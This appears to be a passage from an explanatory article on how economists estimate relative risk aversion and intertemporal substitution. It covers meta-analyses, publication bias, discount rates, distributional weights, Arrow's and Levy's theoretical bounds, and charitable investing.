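*Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2015) examined 2,735 estimates of ψ from 169 published studies. A negative ψ would mean that households plan slower consumption growth when the return on saving rises, which few economists would believe. Havranek found that researchers discard negative and insignificant estimates too often, and that this raises the average ψ by about 0.5. Differences in method mattered much less, except for whether a study used national data or household surveys.

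After the correction, the average ψ is zero for national data, although the published estimates are on average two standard errors from zero. For surveys of households that own assets, it is 0.3 to 0.4. Under power utility, that range implies a γ of 2.5 to 3.3, which is the source of the value near 3. The zero for national data would imply an infinite γ, but it more likely arises because many households have few savings and cannot borrow, so national consumption barely responds to interest rates, whatever those households feel about risk. The figure for asset holders is therefore the better guide to preferences.

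The estimates cover 104 countries. Havránek, Horváth and colleagues, in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found that households shift more consumption over time in rich countries and in countries where many people own shares. Studies of rich households or asset holders also find a larger ψ. Under power utility a larger ψ means a smaller γ, which fits the lower risk aversion that Elminejad and colleagues found among stockholders. But poor households may also shift little consumption because they spend most of their income on necessities.

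Selective reporting raises estimates of ψ, which lowers any γ that economists get by inverting them, but it raises direct estimates of γ. Correcting for it moves the two sets of results apart, to about 3 from saving behaviour and about 1 from the economics papers that estimate γ directly. If both corrected values are right, power utility is wrong, and people dislike uneven consumption over time more than they dislike risk. Under Epstein-Zin preferences, such people would rather learn their future consumption late, whereas finance models usually assume that people would rather learn it early.

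*Intertemporal Substitution In Consumption*, a literature review, argues that models which depart from power utility support considerably higher values of ψ than Hall's early estimates near zero. γ can't be inferred from those values, though, because it generally isn't the reciprocal of ψ in such models.

### A pooled value of 1.6

In *Elasticity of marginal utility of income for distributional weighting and social discounting*, Acland and Greenberg (2023) sought a value for the elasticity of marginal utility that governments could use in cost-benefit analysis. They searched for every US and UK estimate and found 168 studies using seven methods.

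| Method | What researchers observe | Estimates found |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | How consumption growth responds to interest rates | 1,691 |
| Consumer demand | How purchases, often of food, respond to income and prices | 13 |
| Time-budget experiments | How participants split money between earlier and later payments | 9 |
| Income tax | How steeply tax rates rise with income | 6 |
| Insurance | How much cover people buy at different prices | 4 |
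| Well-being | How reported satisfaction rises with income | 2 |
| Expert survey | What economists think the value is | 1 |

They then dropped ten studies, six of them because they gave no standard errors. The other four were the time-budget experiments, which counted every choice as an independent observation and so made their estimates look far too precise. In one of them, 47 participants made 4,418 choices.

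The remaining 158 studies contain 1,711 estimates, with a weighted mean of 1.61 and a 95 percent interval of 1.18 to 2.05. A person with a γ of 1.61 would accept a guaranteed 68,200 dollars a year in place of the gamble between 50,000 and 100,000.

Saving studies supply 99 percent of these estimates, and all but one of those studies come from the collection that Havranek also used. The values of 1.6 and 3 are therefore based largely on the same evidence. Acland and Greenberg's result is affected by their choices not to correct for selective reporting and to invert each estimate of ψ before averaging.

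### Inverting averages and averaging inverses

For positive numbers that differ, the mean of the inverses is always larger than the inverse of the mean. For example, if three estimates of ψ are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, their mean is 0.53, and the inverse of that is 1.9. But their inverses are 10, 2 and 1, which average 4.3.

How to average the estimates depends on why they differ. If they are the true values for three households with power utility, the average γ is 4.3. If they are three equally noisy measurements of a single ψ, the best guess is 0.53 for ψ and about 1.9 for γ. In that case, noise inflates the 4.3 figure, because a measurement near zero has a very large inverse.

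Weighting by precision has the opposite effect. The standard error of 1/ψ is approximately the standard error of ψ divided by ψ². If all three estimates of ψ have a standard error of 0.1, their inverses have standard errors of 10, 0.4 and 0.1. An inverse-variance average then gives 94 percent of the weight to the γ of 1. The table also shows the calculation for a second set of estimates, which could be three noisy measurements of a true ψ of one third.

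| Estimates of ψ, equally precise | Inverse of the mean | Mean of the inverses | Inverse-variance mean of the inverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.03, 0.33, 0.63 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 1.7 |

In the second set, the true γ is 3 and there is no selective reporting, yet the precision-weighted average is 1.7. If Acland and Greenberg converted standard errors in the usual way, this effect could explain much of the gap between their 1.61 and the 3 implied by Havranek.

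Their weights may strengthen the effect. They give every estimate in a study the same weight, one divided by the sum of the study's variances. Inverting a ψ near zero gives an estimate with a huge variance, so a single one would remove nearly all of its study's influence. The results fit this explanation. Among the saving estimates, 14 percent of the values of γ are negative and 26 percent are above 5, but leaving out the lowest and highest tenth of all estimates does not change the mean of 1.612.

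Acland and Greenberg note that the inverse of a mean differs from the mean of the inverses. Inverting the average US estimate of ψ gives 1.68, which is close to their own result, but they call this largely coincidental.

### The case against publication bias

Acland and Greenberg think publication bias is unlikely to have affected their mean much, for three reasons:

- More than half of the saving estimates (54.7 percent) are statistically insignificant, so journals do publish such results.
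- Many published estimates are implausible, including the negative ones and those above 5.
- By their calculation, it would take about 100 unpublished studies, all with a γ of 4, to raise the mean to the top of its interval.

None of these rules out a large bias. If data are noisy, most unselected estimates will be insignificant, so many insignificant estimates may be missing even from a literature in which half are insignificant. The published negative values show only that selection is incomplete. The figure of 100 also looks too high. If the missing studies carried the average weight, about 35 would be enough, because (158 × 1.61 + 35 × 4) / 193 is 2.04. Researchers can also bias the results without leaving any study unpublished, by trying new instruments until ψ is positive.

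They did not regress the estimates on their standard errors, the usual test for selection. That test would mislead on inverted estimates anyway, because inversion makes high values of γ noisy even without selection. It is better to test the estimates of ψ themselves. Havranek did so on a sample that includes nearly all the same studies, and found strong selection.

### Differences between methods

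The weighted mean is 1.66 for saving studies, 1.21 for consumer demand studies and 1.46 for the rest. When Acland and Greenberg put method, country, type of data and date into one regression, none of the differences was significant. Elminejad and colleagues, by contrast, found that γ varied by several points with the journal's field, the country and the form of the utility function.

Both findings can be true, partly because only 20 of the 1,711 estimates come from methods other than saving. Given the standard errors, the gap between saving and consumer demand studies would have to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, so the data could not reliably distinguish a γ of 1.2 from one of 1.7. Weighting also contributes, since Acland and Greenberg give extreme estimates almost no influence, while Elminejad and colleagues cap them but then apparently count all estimates equally.

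The two regressions also compare different things. Elminejad and colleagues used only studies that separate γ from ψ, in which γ usually depends on a small covariance and is therefore very sensitive to the data. In their sample, the statistical technique made little difference, which agrees with the other study. The largest gap was between economics and finance journals, a comparison the other regression does not include.

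In the pooled data, estimates from studies published in the twentieth century average 1.89 and those from later studies 1.11, a gap of nearly three standard errors before controlling for other features. Estimates from household surveys average 1.78 and those from national data 1.55. Havranek's corrected values of ψ imply the opposite, with a far higher γ in national data than in household surveys.

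### Five methods for one country

In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, Groom and Maddison (2018) checked the elasticity of 1 used in the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging public projects. They made new estimates with four methods and added an earlier estimate by Richard Layard and colleagues, which was based on well-being surveys.

Their tax method assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. With log utility, a tax that takes the same percentage from everyone does this. Steeper taxes imply a higher γ:

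γ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

A person who pays 20 percent of their income in tax, and 30 percent on the last pound, implies a γ of 1.6.

The food method, which goes back to Ragnar Frisch, compares the effects of income and prices on food purchases. In the UK data, a 1 percent rise in income raises food purchases by 0.393 percent, while a 1 percent price cut raises them by 0.106 percent, not counting the effect of being made richer by the cut. After a small adjustment for food's share of spending, a 1 percent rise in income has about the same effect as a 3.5 percent price cut. If the enjoyment of food does not depend on what else people buy, a 1 percent rise in income must lower the value of an extra pound by about 3.5 percent.

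The table gives their estimates, with the share of the weight that each receives in an inverse-variance average.

| Method | γ | Standard error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, weighted by number of taxpayers | 1.52 | 0.05 | 85% |
| Income tax since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Saving | 1.58 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Food demand | 3.57 | 2.19 | under 0.1% |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 | 3% |
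| Well-being | 1.32 | 0.17 | 7% |

The pooled value is 1.53, with a 95 percent interval of 1.44 to 1.61, which excludes the Treasury's value of 1. A random-effects average gives 1.59 (1.36 to 1.83). The first interval is narrow largely because of one tax estimate with a small standard error. That error reflects how closely the formula fits the tax schedule, not whether governments aim for equal sacrifice. Without that estimate, the pooled value is 1.60 (1.38 to 1.82), and the interval still excludes 1.

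The saving estimate is also less reliable than it looks. Yogo's ψ of about 0.17 for the UK implies a γ of about 6. Groom and Maddison preferred an ordinary regression without instruments because their tests found no sign that surprises had distorted it. As a check, they used instruments, but lagged them by only one quarter, so Hall's timing problem can affect them.

Groom and Maddison could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure the same number, though the result was close to significant (p = 0.076). The test is weak because it uses only six estimates, and averages can agree even if the people who fear risk most are not the ones who care most about inequality. The surveys by Atkinson and colleagues gave medians of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality and 8.8 for time. Groom and Maddison suggest that the surveys' use of hypothetical questions may explain this spread.

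### Discount rates and distributional weights

Governments use the elasticity of marginal utility to decide how much future benefits are worth today. The Ramsey rule, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, gives the discount rate as

discount rate = δ + γ × g

where δ covers impatience and, in the UK, the risk of catastrophe, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will be worth less to them. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the Treasury was still using an elasticity of 1 in 2026, along with growth of 2 percent. With δ at 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 3.5 percent.

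| γ | Discount rate | Value today of £1,000 in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | £179 |
| 1.6 | 4.7% | £101 |
| 3 | 7.5% | £27 |

These figures hold the discount rate constant, whereas the Treasury lowers it for benefits more than 30 years away. A flood barrier that passes the test at a γ of 1 could easily fail at 3. A rate of 7.5 percent is also far above the return on safe assets, which is the risk-free rate puzzle again. Groom and Maddison thought even the 4.5 percent from their γ of 1.5 looked high for a safe rate, and recommended revising all the parameters together. Growth matters as much as γ. With growth of 1 percent, close to the UK average since 1830, a γ of 1.5 gives a discount rate of only 3 percent.

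The same elasticity determines distributional weights, which give a dollar more value when it goes to a poorer household. The weight is the ratio of median income to the household's income, raised to the power γ. The table uses the 2021 US household incomes that Acland and Greenberg report.

| Household income | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 1.6 | Weight, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44,250 (25th percentile) | 1.77 | 2.50 | 5.56 |
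| $78,400 (median) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $128,000 (75th percentile) | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| $272,000 (95th percentile) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Suppose a regulation gives 30 dollars to a household at the 25th percentile of income and costs one at the 75th percentile 100 dollars. Without weights, it fails a cost-benefit test. With a γ of 1 it still fails, but only narrowly, because the gain counts as 53 dollars and the loss as 61. With a γ of 1.6 it passes, because the gain counts as 75 dollars and the loss as 46. With a γ of 3 it passes by a wider margin, with a gain of 167 dollars and a loss of 23.

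The weights become extreme for the very poor. At γ = 1.6, a household with $5,000 gets a weight of 82. In their applied work, Acland and Greenberg therefore keep all weights between 0.5 and 5. With those limits, a household at the 75th percentile gets a weight of 0.5 whether γ is 1.6 or 3.

### Whether choices reveal the value of money

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that data on choices cannot supply these weights without strong assumptions. A person with a γ of 1 values an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000 dollars as much as a sure 70,700. On a logarithmic scale of well-being, going from 50,000 to 70,700 adds as much as going from 70,700 to 100,000. But an economist could also measure this person's well-being by the certainty equivalent, in dollars. That scale ranks every gamble in the same order, so the person's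 choices fit it equally well, but on it each dollar is worth the same to rich and poor.

The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid this problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to well-being itself, which leaves only the logarithmic scale. Hammitt treats this neutrality as a further assumption that evidence on choices cannot test. He has similar objections to the other methods. People may save because they prefer steady consumption, whatever an extra dollar adds to their well-being. Estimates from well-being surveys assume that everyone uses the answer scale in the same, evenly spaced way. Tax schedules may reflect special concern for the poor and worries about discouraging work.

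Differences between people make the problem worse. Suppose one person has a γ of 1 and another a γ of 3. If a dollar is worth the same to both at an income of 25,000 dollars, it is worth 16 times as much to the person with the lower γ at 100,000. If it is worth the same to both at 100,000, it is worth 16 times as much to the person with the higher γ at 25,000. Their choices cannot show at which income a dollar is worth the same to both.

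Acland and Greenberg accept that every method needs strong assumptions, but argue that economic analysis of policy already relies on models with such assumptions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective at assessing government* (2025) also defends weights, arguing that ordinary analysis is biased against people with low incomes. Leaving weights out is also a judgement, since equal weights amount to an elasticity of marginal utility of zero. In 2025 the US government nonetheless revoked its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis and restored the 2003 version, which does not endorse weighting.

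The objection does not affect γ as a measure of risk aversion, which models of share prices need. But it means that an estimate of γ near 1 from asset returns cannot establish that a dollar is worth twice as much to a family with half the income. Hammitt concludes that governments must choose the weights by judgement, and mentions a 2018 survey in which about 200 economists gave their own values for the elasticity, with a mean of 1.3 and a median of 1.

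## Arguments for and against a value close to one

Economists can also argue for a value of γ without data, by working out which choices each value implies and asking whether anyone would make them. Kenneth Arrow and Moshe Levy both concluded this way that γ must be close to 1. Their arguments depend on how people would behave with almost no wealth or enormous wealth, so they apply much less to people on ordinary incomes.

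### Arrow's argument from bounded utility

Arrow's case, made in the 1971 book *Essays in the Theory of Risk-Bearing*, assumes that utility has a ceiling and a floor. If utility has no ceiling, a person will give up any sure sum for a tiny chance at a large enough prize. Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, gives the example of someone who forgoes 100 million dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a blank cheque. If utility has no floor, a person will prefer a sure cent to a 50-50 gamble between 100 million dollars and some tiny fraction of a cent.

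Under power utility, each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−γ) times as much utility as the doubling before it. If γ is 0.5, each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the last, so utility has no ceiling. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so utility approaches a ceiling, but each halving takes away twice as much as the last, so there is no floor. If γ is 1, every doubling adds the same amount and every halving removes that amount, so log utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor.

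No constant γ satisfies Arrow's assumption that utility is bounded. As consumption falls towards zero, γ cannot settle at a value above 1, and as consumption grows without limit, it cannot settle at a value below 1. Arrow concluded that γ must stay around 1, perhaps a little lower for the poor and a little higher for the rich.

Arrow's conditions apply only at the two extremes, so the conclusion does not follow for the incomes in between. Suppose a person's γ depends on yearly consumption c, in dollars, like this:

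γ = 10 × c / (c + 1,000)

A person's utility can have both a floor and a ceiling if their relative risk aversion (γ) rises from about 0.1 at 10 dollars a year to 5 at 1,000 dollars and 9.8 at 50,000 dollars. Bounded utility is therefore compatible with a γ near 10 for nearly everybody in a rich country.

### Levy's two gambles

Levy accepts that paradoxes about unlimited prizes may not matter, because a prize larger than the world's total wealth is meaningless. He therefore considers only amounts from one cent to $1,000 trillion ($10^15), which is roughly that total. He assumes power utility over a person's total wealth.

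The first gamble sets the lower bound. A person has a 1 percent chance of owning all the wealth in the world and a 99 percent chance of having one dollar. The sure wealth X that would be exactly as good satisfies

X^(1−γ) = 0.01 × (10^15)^(1−γ) + 0.99

If γ is well below 1, the 0.99 is negligible, and X is about 10^(15 − 2/(1−γ)). If γ is 0.5, the exponent is 11, so the person would turn down almost 100 billion dollars to take the gamble. If γ is 0.75, the exponent is 7, and the person would turn down almost 10 million dollars. Levy thinks hardly anyone would do that, so γ must be above 0.75.

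The second gamble sets the upper bound. A person with one dollar can keep it or take an even chance of having one cent or X dollars. They are indifferent if

X^(1−γ) = 2 − 0.01^(1−γ)

When γ is above 1, the last term equals 100^(γ−1), which reaches 2 when γ is 1 + ln 2 / ln 100, or 1.15. The right-hand side is then zero, so no prize is large enough to make a person with this γ or a higher one give up the dollar.

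The table gives the exact solutions for both gambles.

| γ | Sure wealth as good as a 1% chance of the world's wealth (otherwise $1) | Prize needed to risk $1 on an even chance of one cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $100 billion | $3.61 |
| 0.75 | $10.7 million | $8.04 |
| 0.9 | $14.46 | $23.13 |
| 1 | $1.41 | $100 |
| 1.1 | $1.10 | $6,580 |
| 1.15 | $1.07 | more than the world's wealth |

The value that Levy recommends also implies a strange choice. Someone with a γ of 1 would take 1.42 dollars instead of the first gamble, giving up a 1 percent chance of owning everything for an extra 42 cents. Levy asks whether the sure sum is too high but not whether it is too low. A person who would accept no less than 1,000 dollars in place of the gamble has a γ of about 0.85 or less.

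The second gamble also fits values below 1 better. Levy expects most people to ask for a prize of between 2 and 100 dollars, which corresponds to a γ between 0 and 1, with log utility at the top of that range. If γ were the same at every level of wealth, these intuitions would point to a value a little below 1.

### How large a loss people would risk

The bound of 1.15 comes from a gamble in which a person stands to lose 99 percent of their wealth. The same reasoning works for any loss. Suppose a person has an even chance of losing a fraction L of their wealth or gaining any amount, however large. With a γ above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even an unlimited gain adds only a finite amount. The loss outweighs that amount once γ reaches

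γ = 1 + ln 2 / (−ln(1 − L))

| Share of wealth at risk | γ at which no gain is large enough |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.15 |
| 75% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 29% | 3 |
| 20% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 7.6 |
| 7.4% | 10 |
| 2.4% | 30 |

The upper bound on γ therefore depends on which refusal seems absurd. Somebody who consumes 75,000 dollars a year and has a γ of 2 will refuse an even chance of living on 37,500 for good, however much they could win otherwise. Many people might refuse that, since they could lose their home and could use only so much of a trillion dollars. Somebody with a γ of 10 will refuse even odds of losing about 5,600 dollars a year for any prize at all, which is much harder to defend.

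The bounds hardly depend on the prize being unlimited, which is hard to imagine. If the prize is only ten times the person's present consumption, the bound for a 50 percent loss falls from 2 to 1.9, and the bound for a 20 percent loss stays at 4.1. A reader who finds it absurd to refuse any gain for fear of a 20 percent loss should reject a γ of 5, but has no reason to reject a γ of 2 or 3. Chetty's bound of about 2, derived from working hours, is looser than Levy's but has the advantage of being based on what people do.

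### Having one dollar in the world

Few people have reliable intuitions about a total wealth of one dollar. In a model of lifetime choices, wealth includes future earnings, public support and help from relatives. Someone with an empty bank account still has most of these, and a reader who imagines having one dollar probably assumes them without noticing.

Even modest resources of this kind effectively remove the upper bound on γ. If a person has 10,000 dollars' worth of other resources in addition to the one dollar, the second gamble puts only about 0.01 percent of their wealth at risk, and by the formula they will refuse every prize only if their γ is about 7,000 or more. Most people's willingness to stake a dollar for 100 dollars is therefore compatible with nearly any γ.

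Levy also considers people who need a minimum level of wealth S to survive and have power utility over whatever they have above it. If the gambles are about one dollar above S, the same bounds of 0.75 and 1.15 apply to the power in the utility function. But relative risk aversion is now that power multiplied by W / (W − S), where W is total wealth. With a power of 1 and a minimum of 20,000 dollars, relative risk aversion is about 1.7 for someone with 50,000 dollars and 5 for someone with 25,000.

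The bounds also require γ to be the same at one cent, 50,000 dollars and 1,000 trillion dollars. The person in the bounded-utility example, whose γ is 9.8 at 50,000 dollars, passes both of Levy's tests. They would risk their dollar for a prize of about 2 dollars, and they value a 1 percent chance of the world's wealth at only 2.12 dollars. They pass because they are almost indifferent to risk when they have next to nothing. That may be unrealistic, but neither gamble measures how cautious they are at 50,000 dollars.

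Levy cites several studies that support a constant γ, and Breunig and Freestone could not reject a constant value for Australian households. These studies compare people with ordinary amounts of wealth, so they justify power utility as an approximation over that range, even if it gives absurd answers for a person with one cent.

Levy argues that economists who accept power utility for major decisions should set γ close to 1, though he allows that they could abandon power utility instead. He adds that most estimates of γ are between 0 and 2, but he supports this with a short list of studies. In the much larger sample that Elminejad and colleagues collected, the median estimate is 3.77, although the median in economics journals is 1.26.

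*Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* appeared in a 2025 issue of *Annals of Operations Research*. Its publication record lists seven citations, and nobody appears to have published a reply.

### High values and small gambles

Some economists have defended values of γ far above 10. Kandel and Stambaugh (1991), in *Asset Returns and Intertemporal Preferences*, argued that even a γ of 30 implies reasonable behaviour if a gamble puts only about 1 percent of a person's wealth at risk. The table shows the gain that a person who consumes 75,000 dollars a year would need before accepting an even chance of each loss.

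| γ | To risk $750 (1%) | To risk $7,500 (10%) | To risk $15,000 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $758 | $8,333 | $18,750 |
| 2 | $765 | $9,375 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $789 | $15,300 | no gain is enough |
| 10 | $833 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |
| 30 | $1,076 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

In the first column, a γ of 30 looks reasonable. Many people would want at least 1,076 dollars before they risked 750, and 765 dollars may seem too little. In the other columns, only low values of γ look sensible. An economist will therefore conclude that γ is high if judging by gambles over 1 percent of a person's wealth, and low if judging by gambles over a third.

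The size of the gamble matters for the equity premium puzzle because national consumption varies little. *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle* (Epstein and Zin, 1990) points out that a model of national data depends mainly on how people treat small gambles, whereas economists tend to judge whether γ is plausible by imagining large ones. By then, several researchers had found that such models fit share and bond returns fairly well with a γ of 20 to 30.

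In *The Equity Premium: It's Still a Puzzle* (1996), Narayana Kocherlakota acknowledged the argument about small gambles but replied that the vast majority of economists think a γ above 10, or even above 5, implies very implausible behaviour. A stronger reply than this appeal to economists' opinions is that, under power utility, a person cannot be cautious about small gambles alone. Someone with a γ of 30 will refuse a 50–50 bet that risks 1,800 of their 75,000 dollars, whatever they could win. Rabin's theorem extends this result to any utility curve that flattens.

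The argument is therefore better evidence against power utility than for a γ of 30. Epstein and Zin drew that conclusion and proposed preferences under which people are more averse to small gambles. Under expected utility, the amount a person will pay to avoid a small gamble is proportional to its variance, so it shrinks quickly as the gamble gets smaller. Under their alternative, the amount is proportional to the standard deviation, because people give the worse outcome more weight than its probability.

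For example, suppose a person gives the worse side of an even gamble a weight of 0.536 instead of 0.5. They will pay about 7 percent of the stake, whatever its size, to avoid the gamble. An economist who assumed power utility and used the ½γσ² rule would infer a γ of about 14 from a gamble over 1 percent of consumption, and about 1.4 from a gamble over 10 percent.

These preferences explained only part of the puzzle. Epstein and Zin could produce an equity premium of 1.6 percentage points with a safe interest rate of 2.6 percent, but the actual figures were about 6 points and 0.8 percent.

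### From a γ of one to log utility

Elminejad and colleagues argue that a mean γ of 1 does not support log utility. Log utility requires both γ and ψ to equal 1, and Havranek's corrected estimate of ψ is about one third.

Most of the studies behind that estimate assume power utility, so on Kocherlakota's view they are more informative about γ, which would then be 3 instead of 1. The evidence on saving counts against log utility either way.

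The choice of ψ has large effects even without uncertainty. With log utility, where ψ is 1, a household that discounts the future by 1 percent a year and earns a safe, permanent return on its wealth will spend 1 percent of that wealth each year, whether the return is 3 or 5 percent. With a ψ of one third, it will spend 2.3 percent at the lower return and 3.7 percent at the higher one. If ψ is really one third, a modeller who chose log utility because γ seemed to be 1 would get a household that saves far too much.

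A person can consistently have both a low γ and a low ψ. A household may prefer steady spending over the years because uneven spending would require it to keep changing its home and car, and because it cannot easily postpone having children. It may still not mind gambling much.

In Kandel and Stambaugh's model of share prices, γ strongly affects average returns, whereas the volatility and predictability of returns depend mainly on ψ. A model with log utility would therefore misstate volatility if ψ is one third, even if γ is one.

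Economists who use power utility need one number that fits both γ and ψ. For finance, Elminejad and colleagues suggest a γ of 3, which is within their corrected range of 2 to 7 and is the reciprocal of a ψ of one third. They also consider 5, the second most common calibration, plausible in finance but not in economics. In economics, no single number fits both the corrected γ of 1 and a ψ of one third, so the two need separate parameters.

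The case for 3 depends mostly on the evidence about saving, because the corrected estimates for finance range widely, from 0.6 to 11.2. A γ of 3 also solves neither the equity premium puzzle nor the risk-free rate puzzle. With annual US data and a correlation of 0.4 between share returns and consumption growth, it implies a premium of only about 0.7 percentage points. A γ of 3 seems to describe people's preferences, but a modeller who uses it has to explain share prices in some other way.

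### The geometric mean and long-run investing

An investor with log utility always chooses the investment with the highest geometric mean return. Over a long enough period, that investment will almost certainly end up ahead of any other. Levy considers this a strong reason for long-run investors to prefer shares to bonds.

Suppose an investor can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a fund that each year has an even chance of growing by 80 percent or shrinking by 40 percent. The fund's geometric mean return is 3.9 percent a year. It has a 76 percent chance of being ahead of cash after 100 years and about a 99 percent chance after 1,000.

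Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson objected in 1974 that this does not make the fund the better choice. To an investor with a γ of 2, each year in the fund is as bad as a certain loss of 10 percent, so this investor should hold cash no matter how long the period is. The fund will probably come out ahead, but in the unlikely cases where it doesn't, the investor is left with so little that those cases outweigh the rest.

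Levy accepts the mathematics of Merton and Samuelson's objection, but replies that it has little economic relevance because a γ other than 1 leads to paradoxical choices. This reply works only if his bounds hold. An investor with a γ of 2 must refuse to risk half of their wealth for any gain, which is cautious but not clearly absurd. Merton and Samuelson's objection applies in full to that investor.

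### Investing money meant for charity

Some donors in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money, have argued over the same question. For them, γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as more money reaches a cause. Under the Merton formula, an investor with a γ of 1 should borrow to buy shares. If γ is 0.38, the excess return is 6 percent and volatility is 18 percent, the formula implies that a charitable fund should hold 487 percent of its money in shares, borrowing nearly four dollars for every dollar of its own.

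The value of 0.38 comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which in 2021 fitted curves to projections by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The projections described how much good extra money would do as spending on GiveWell's top charities increased. A γ of 0.38 means that each 10 percent increase in spending lowers the value of the next dollar by a little under 4 percent.

A low value is plausible for a donor, who can use a larger budget to help more people as well as to give more to each. Suppose households are ranked from poorest to richest, with incomes that rise steadily from zero, and the donor brings the poorest up to a common level. Doubling that level means giving twice as much to the very poorest and helping twice as many households, which costs four times as much. If each household has a γ of 1, quadrupling the budget therefore halves the value of an extra dollar. If the donor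 gave only to a single household with no other income, it would cut that value to a quarter. The donor's γ in this example is half that of the households, and it may be lower still for a donor who can also move between causes.

Those who favour more cautious investment reply that the 0.38 was calculated with everything else held constant. When share prices fall, other donors also have less to give, and poor people may earn less. For example, a fund might supply a tenth of the money for a cause in which the value of an extra dollar falls with a γ of 1.5. If the fund alone loses half of its assets, the cause loses 5 percent of its money, and an extra dollar becomes 8 percent more valuable. If all the cause's money halves at once, an extra dollar becomes 183 percent more valuable. A small fund can therefore take risks that other funders do not share, but most funders are exposed to the stock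 market.

Advocates of riskier portfolios answer that much of what poor people rely on does not follow the stock market from year to year. Subsistence farming supplies about half of the calories in rural Africa, and government budgets and foreign aid also change slowly. These resources probably follow share prices more closely over several decades, but a fund that spends 7 percent of its assets a year will have spent about three quarters of today's money within 20 years.

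The two sides also disagree about future donations. Some treat them as a safe asset, like a young worker's future wages, which would justify putting almost all of today's money into shares. Others point out that causes lose popularity, and that many large donors in this movement made their money in technology companies, whose value tends to fall furthest when the market falls. They conclude that future donations are already a risky asset, so the money in hand should be invested more safely. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to the movement, collapsed in 2022, when share prices also fell sharply.

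Some donors have used the geometric mean argument to justify a γ of 1. Their argument fails for the reason Merton and Samuelson gave, which Samuelson repeated in 1979. A rule that probably leaves a fund with more money can still do less good on average.

The better arguments on both sides depend on facts that nobody has measured well, such as how closely a cause's other funding follows the stock market. Estimates of how individuals treat risks to their own consumption don't measure those facts. Even if γ is 1 for each household, it could be 0.5 for a donor who can keep reaching more households, or above 1 for a donor whose cause loses most of its funding in a crash.
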